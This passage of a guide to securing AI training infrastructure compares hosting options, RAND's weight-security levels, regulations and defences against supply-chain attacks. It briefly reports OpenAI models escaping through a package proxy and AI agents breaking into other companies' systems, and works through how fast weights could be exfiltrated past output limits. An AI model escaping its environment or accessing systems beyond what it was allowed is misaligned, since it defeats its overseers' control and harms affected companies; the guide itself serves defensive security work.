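| Altered machine image | Yes | The image's hash no longer matches |
| Checkpoint copied from shared storage | Yes, if the team encrypted it | Only an approved virtual machine gets the key |
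| Provider's stolen SSH key | Yes, unless the approved image accepts that key | A valid login gives access to decrypted data |
| Side channels | Partly | Confidential mode restricts some GPU timers, but neighbours can still measure delays |
| Staff who can open the server | Partly | They need special equipment, but current processors can't fully resist it |
| Bug in a service that handles several customers in one program | No | All the customers' data is inside the same protected area |
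| Malicious package inside the protected environment | No | It runs with the job's rights and reads what the job reads |

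## How should a training team choose between shared, dedicated and self-owned machines?

A malicious package can read whatever the training job reads, whichever kind of machine the job runs on, so the team needs package defences in every case. The choice of machine determines who else can reach the job: other customers, the platform's staff, and intruders who break in through either.

The table compares five arrangements, again assuming $5 per GPU-hour.

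| Arrangement | Threats that remain | Rough cost | Who does the security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared containers | Container escapes, side channels, and everything in the next row | About $1 an hour for a fifth of a GPU | Mostly the platform |
| Virtual machine with whole GPUs | Hypervisor flaws, and mistakes in the shared network, storage and control plane | $5 an hour per GPU | The platform runs the host, the team updates its own virtual machine |
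| Dedicated bare metal | Altered firmware, and the same shared network, storage and control plane | $40 an hour for eight GPUs, busy or idle | The platform handles firmware and networks, the team handles the rest |
| Confidential virtual machine | Shutdown, physical attacks and forged attestation | $5.70 to $7.40 for the training work of one ordinary GPU-hour | As for a virtual machine, but the team also checks attestation and keeps the keys |
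| Own cluster | The team's own mistakes, insiders, suppliers and break-ins | $256,000 to $270,000 per eight-H100 server in 2024, plus network, power and staff | The team |

Owning machines saves money only if they stay busy. If a server with eight H100s costs $263,000 and the same GPUs rent for $2 an hour each, the purchase price would cover renting all eight for about 16,400 hours, or just under two years of constant use. A group that needs the server a quarter of the time would take seven and a half years to break even, without counting power or staff.

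### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for these decisions comes from the US research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on protecting model weights matches five levels of security to five kinds of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires for dependencies | What it requires for shared machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software | No ban on sharing |
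| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Review suppliers' security | No ban on sharing |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | Keep an inventory of software, and use very little outside code near the weights | No machine shared with another organisation |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Build records that meet SLSA Level 3 for all software | Confidential computing, where available |
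| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software only from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether a platform that meets SL3 stops the intended attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. But some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

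The lower levels are still a useful minimum. SL2 requires organisations to install security updates on production systems within 21 days. Most providers in the 2026 neocloud audit updated monthly or less often, so they would have missed even that deadline.

### Large clouds or dedicated machines?

The main argument for large clouds is that they have more security staff. SL2 requires somebody qualified to be on call at all hours. In a university group with two administrators, each would be on call 26 weeks a year. RAND's advice that small and mid-sized organisations rely on large, trusted security platforms is about security tools, but the same reasoning applies to hosting.

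Large clouds also get more testing from outsiders. According to Nanos and colleagues, Microsoft and Google offer top rewards of more than $100,000 for reporting flaws, while Amazon and Oracle publish rules for researchers but are less generous. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that only the most advanced operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, separated customers' networks with programmable network cards.

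Dedicated machines rule out some attacks altogether, even if the provider is slow to install updates. A stranger can't escape from a container onto a server, or flip bits in its GPU memory, without first getting a program to run there. An owned cluster also doesn't depend on a cloud company's employees or control plane, so a breach like the one at NVIDIA's Brev can't expose the cluster's keys.

The record of real attacks supports small teams using large clouds. Most attackers used stolen credentials or services left open to the internet, and a dedicated server prevents neither. Dedicated machines matter more when a team's model weights are valuable enough to interest an intelligence agency, which has the resources to look for new flaws in the barriers between customers.

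A team can also have both by renting dedicated servers from a hyperscaler. It will probably pay more, since Patel and colleagues found that hyperscalers charged more than neoclouds.

### A university group tuning an open model

Suppose a university group trains an adapter for an open model on public text. Anyone can download the original model, and the group can retrain the adapter if it is lost. The most serious loss would be a stolen cloud credential. A thief who used it to rent 50 eight-GPU servers for a weekend would run up a $96,000 bill.

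Containers on the university's own cluster suit this group best, because the other users are colleagues and several people can share a GPU. If the university has no cluster, the group should rent a virtual machine with a whole GPU from an established cloud provider and ask for a low limit on how many GPUs its account can start. A budget alert is weaker protection, because it usually only sends a message after somebody has spent the money.

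### A hospital training on patient records

Unlike a stolen password, a leaked medical record can't be fixed by replacing it, so a hospital should choose its machines by how well they protect patient records, even if the model has little commercial value. The finished weights need the same protection, because a model can memorise parts of its training text.

A confidential virtual machine with whole GPUs at an established cloud would fit the hospital best. With an ordinary virtual machine, anyone who took control of the hypervisor could read the records. The hospital should keep the decryption key on its own premises and release it only after checking the attestation. This protection would raise the training bill by at most about half, which is much less than a breach would cost. The hospital also needs locked packages and a short list of permitted outgoing addresses, because attestation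 won't detect a malicious package in an approved image.

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a cloud company that stores patient records for a hospital must sign a contract accepting legal duties, even if it holds only encrypted records and has no key. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires a contract, and it normally gives the hospital 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator.

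A hospital with its own data centre and security staff could buy a server instead. It would no longer depend on a cloud provider, but an intruder in its network might also reach the training server.

### A laboratory training a frontier model

A frontier laboratory should choose its machines mainly to prevent theft of its model's weights, because a thief could use the model without any of the developer's restrictions. The laboratory needs its own cluster, or bare metal in a data centre that a provider runs for it alone. In both cases it should run its own control plane.

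Even on a dedicated or self-owned machine, the laboratory's own staff, or someone using their accounts, could steal the weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND therefore wants researchers to use the weights through interfaces that make copying difficult. One example is a server that runs any code a researcher submits but returns only 400 KB of output an hour. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 35 GB. It would take ten years to leak at that rate, compared with 28 seconds over a 10 Gbit/s connection.

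RAND also suggests a looser limit of 1 GB of output a month for each of up to 50 researchers. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could extract the 35 GB model in three weeks. RAND had larger models in mind, and a 1 TB model would take 20 months to extract. The experts disagreed about whether such limits work without severely disrupting legitimate research.

Output limits also do little to protect training methods, since a valuable training script may be smaller than 400 KB. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for such knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

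The most detailed plan for the top level is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The laboratory would do its development on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in smaller enclaves within that network that run only signed code.

Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer above its outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible. Current hardware also does not meet the draft's requirements, partly because the memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the server's processor.

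A laboratory's own models can also be a threat. OpenAI's models escaped through a package proxy in the company's own research environment, so keeping other customers out wouldn't have stopped them. The draft treats such models as an insider threat but leaves defences designed specifically against them to a later version.

### Which rules are binding?

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal requirement, that developers of the most capable general-purpose models adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to comply. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

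The Code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every copy, and using confidential computing "as appropriate". It also requires a review of any software interface with access to the weights. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, so the university group wouldn't have to follow that commitment.

The Code's security measures don't mention third-party packages or other customers on the same platform. Its measures against malicious code are mainly regular software updates. A developer who followed that advice could install the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 minutes after its release. The Code would be more useful if it also included lockfiles, a waiting period before installing new releases, and dedicated machines.

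The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity.

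The Act's reach is not yet clear. In October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. These duties fall on the model's developer, not the company that rents out the GPUs. Cloud providers in the EU have separate duties under the NIS2 directive, which covers supply-chain security and incident reporting.

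In the United States, most of the guidance is voluntary. The Secure Software Development Framework, published by the standards agency NIST, recommends that developers check the origin and integrity of the components they use, and it has a 2024 supplement for AI. Another NIST standard, SP 800-171, becomes binding through contracts when companies handle sensitive information for the US military. RAND includes that standard in SL3.

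In 2024, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which recommends checking model files with hashes and signatures, and running models in hardened containers or virtual machines. Containers are reasonable for confining a model, but not for separating customers from each other.

The leading laboratories' security frameworks are mostly promises that they can revise. A California law that took effect in January 2026 made part of them a legal duty by requiring the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributing doesn't imply endorsing all of it. RAND has outlined stronger alternatives to self-regulation, including a government programme that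 authorises developers for federal use and an industry body that certifies them.

### What to ask a provider

A customer should ask for specific facts and test the answers where possible.

| Question | What the customer can test |
|---|---|
| Do other customers use our physical servers, and what separates us? | Very little, so the contract should specify it |
| Do we get our own Kubernetes cluster? | List the namespaces and nodes the account can see |
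| Which network partitions and InfiniBand keys have you set? | Count the machines visible on the fabric |
| How soon after a security bulletin do you install the fix? | Compare software versions with the bulletins on the first day and every month |
| Which of your employees can log in to our machines or read our logs? | Look for unfamiliar SSH keys and unexplained logins |
| How soon will you report a breach, and which logs will we get? | Request last week's access logs as a trial |

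Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers join NVIDIA's programme for sharing security flaws before publication, so a training team may want to ask a provider whether it has joined. Providers outside the programme start preparing updates only when a flaw is published, which is when attackers can read about it too.

Patel and colleagues advise customers to put network separation in the contract, including virtual networks on Ethernet and, on InfiniBand, the partition keys and the keys that protect the fabric's management functions. Such a clause gives the customer a clear promise to enforce, but the switches still have to be configured correctly, and cloud contracts usually cap what the provider has to pay. A deadline for reporting breaches and a right to see the logs may be more useful than compensation.

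Certificates are useful mainly for ruling providers out. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses whether a company's security controls are suitably designed. For the Type 2 version, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO 27001 certification means that a company has a system for managing security risks. Neither normally requires a tester to rent one account and try to break into another, so a provider could hold both and still have the wrong partition keys.

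A provider with neither certificate has not shown even that much. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that many small neoclouds had neither. When a provider does have a SOC 2 report, the customer should check what exceptions the auditor found and which services the report covers, because a report on the company's billing system is no evidence about its GPU clusters.

### Where a small team should start

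This order puts first the measures that would have stopped the most known attacks, and takes account of how much work each one needs.

1. Lock every package by its hash, select container images by digest, and wait a week before accepting new releases, except for urgent security fixes. A lockfile written beforehand would have kept out the malicious releases of LiteLLM, Lightning, Telnyx and Ultralytics, as well as the fake torchtriton.
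2. Close every management service to the internet. This would have stopped both campaigns against Ray clusters.
3. Give each job short-lived credentials that open only its own data, and cancel old ones. If LiteLLM had cancelled its exposed master key in May, the October attacker couldn't have used it.
4. Allow outgoing connections only to the addresses a job needs. This would have blocked the domains to which the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data, though it takes longer to set up and maintain.
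5. Avoid sharing a host with strangers unless each customer has a separate virtual machine. This would have contained the container escapes that researchers demonstrated on live platforms, but the public record has few criminal attacks of this kind.
6. Accept only safetensors files from outside. This prevents pickle attacks and costs almost nothing when a model is available in both formats.

A team can postpone confidential computing unless its data is as sensitive as the hospital's. Defences against side channels are even less urgent, since nobody has publicly documented a criminal using a side channel against a training job.
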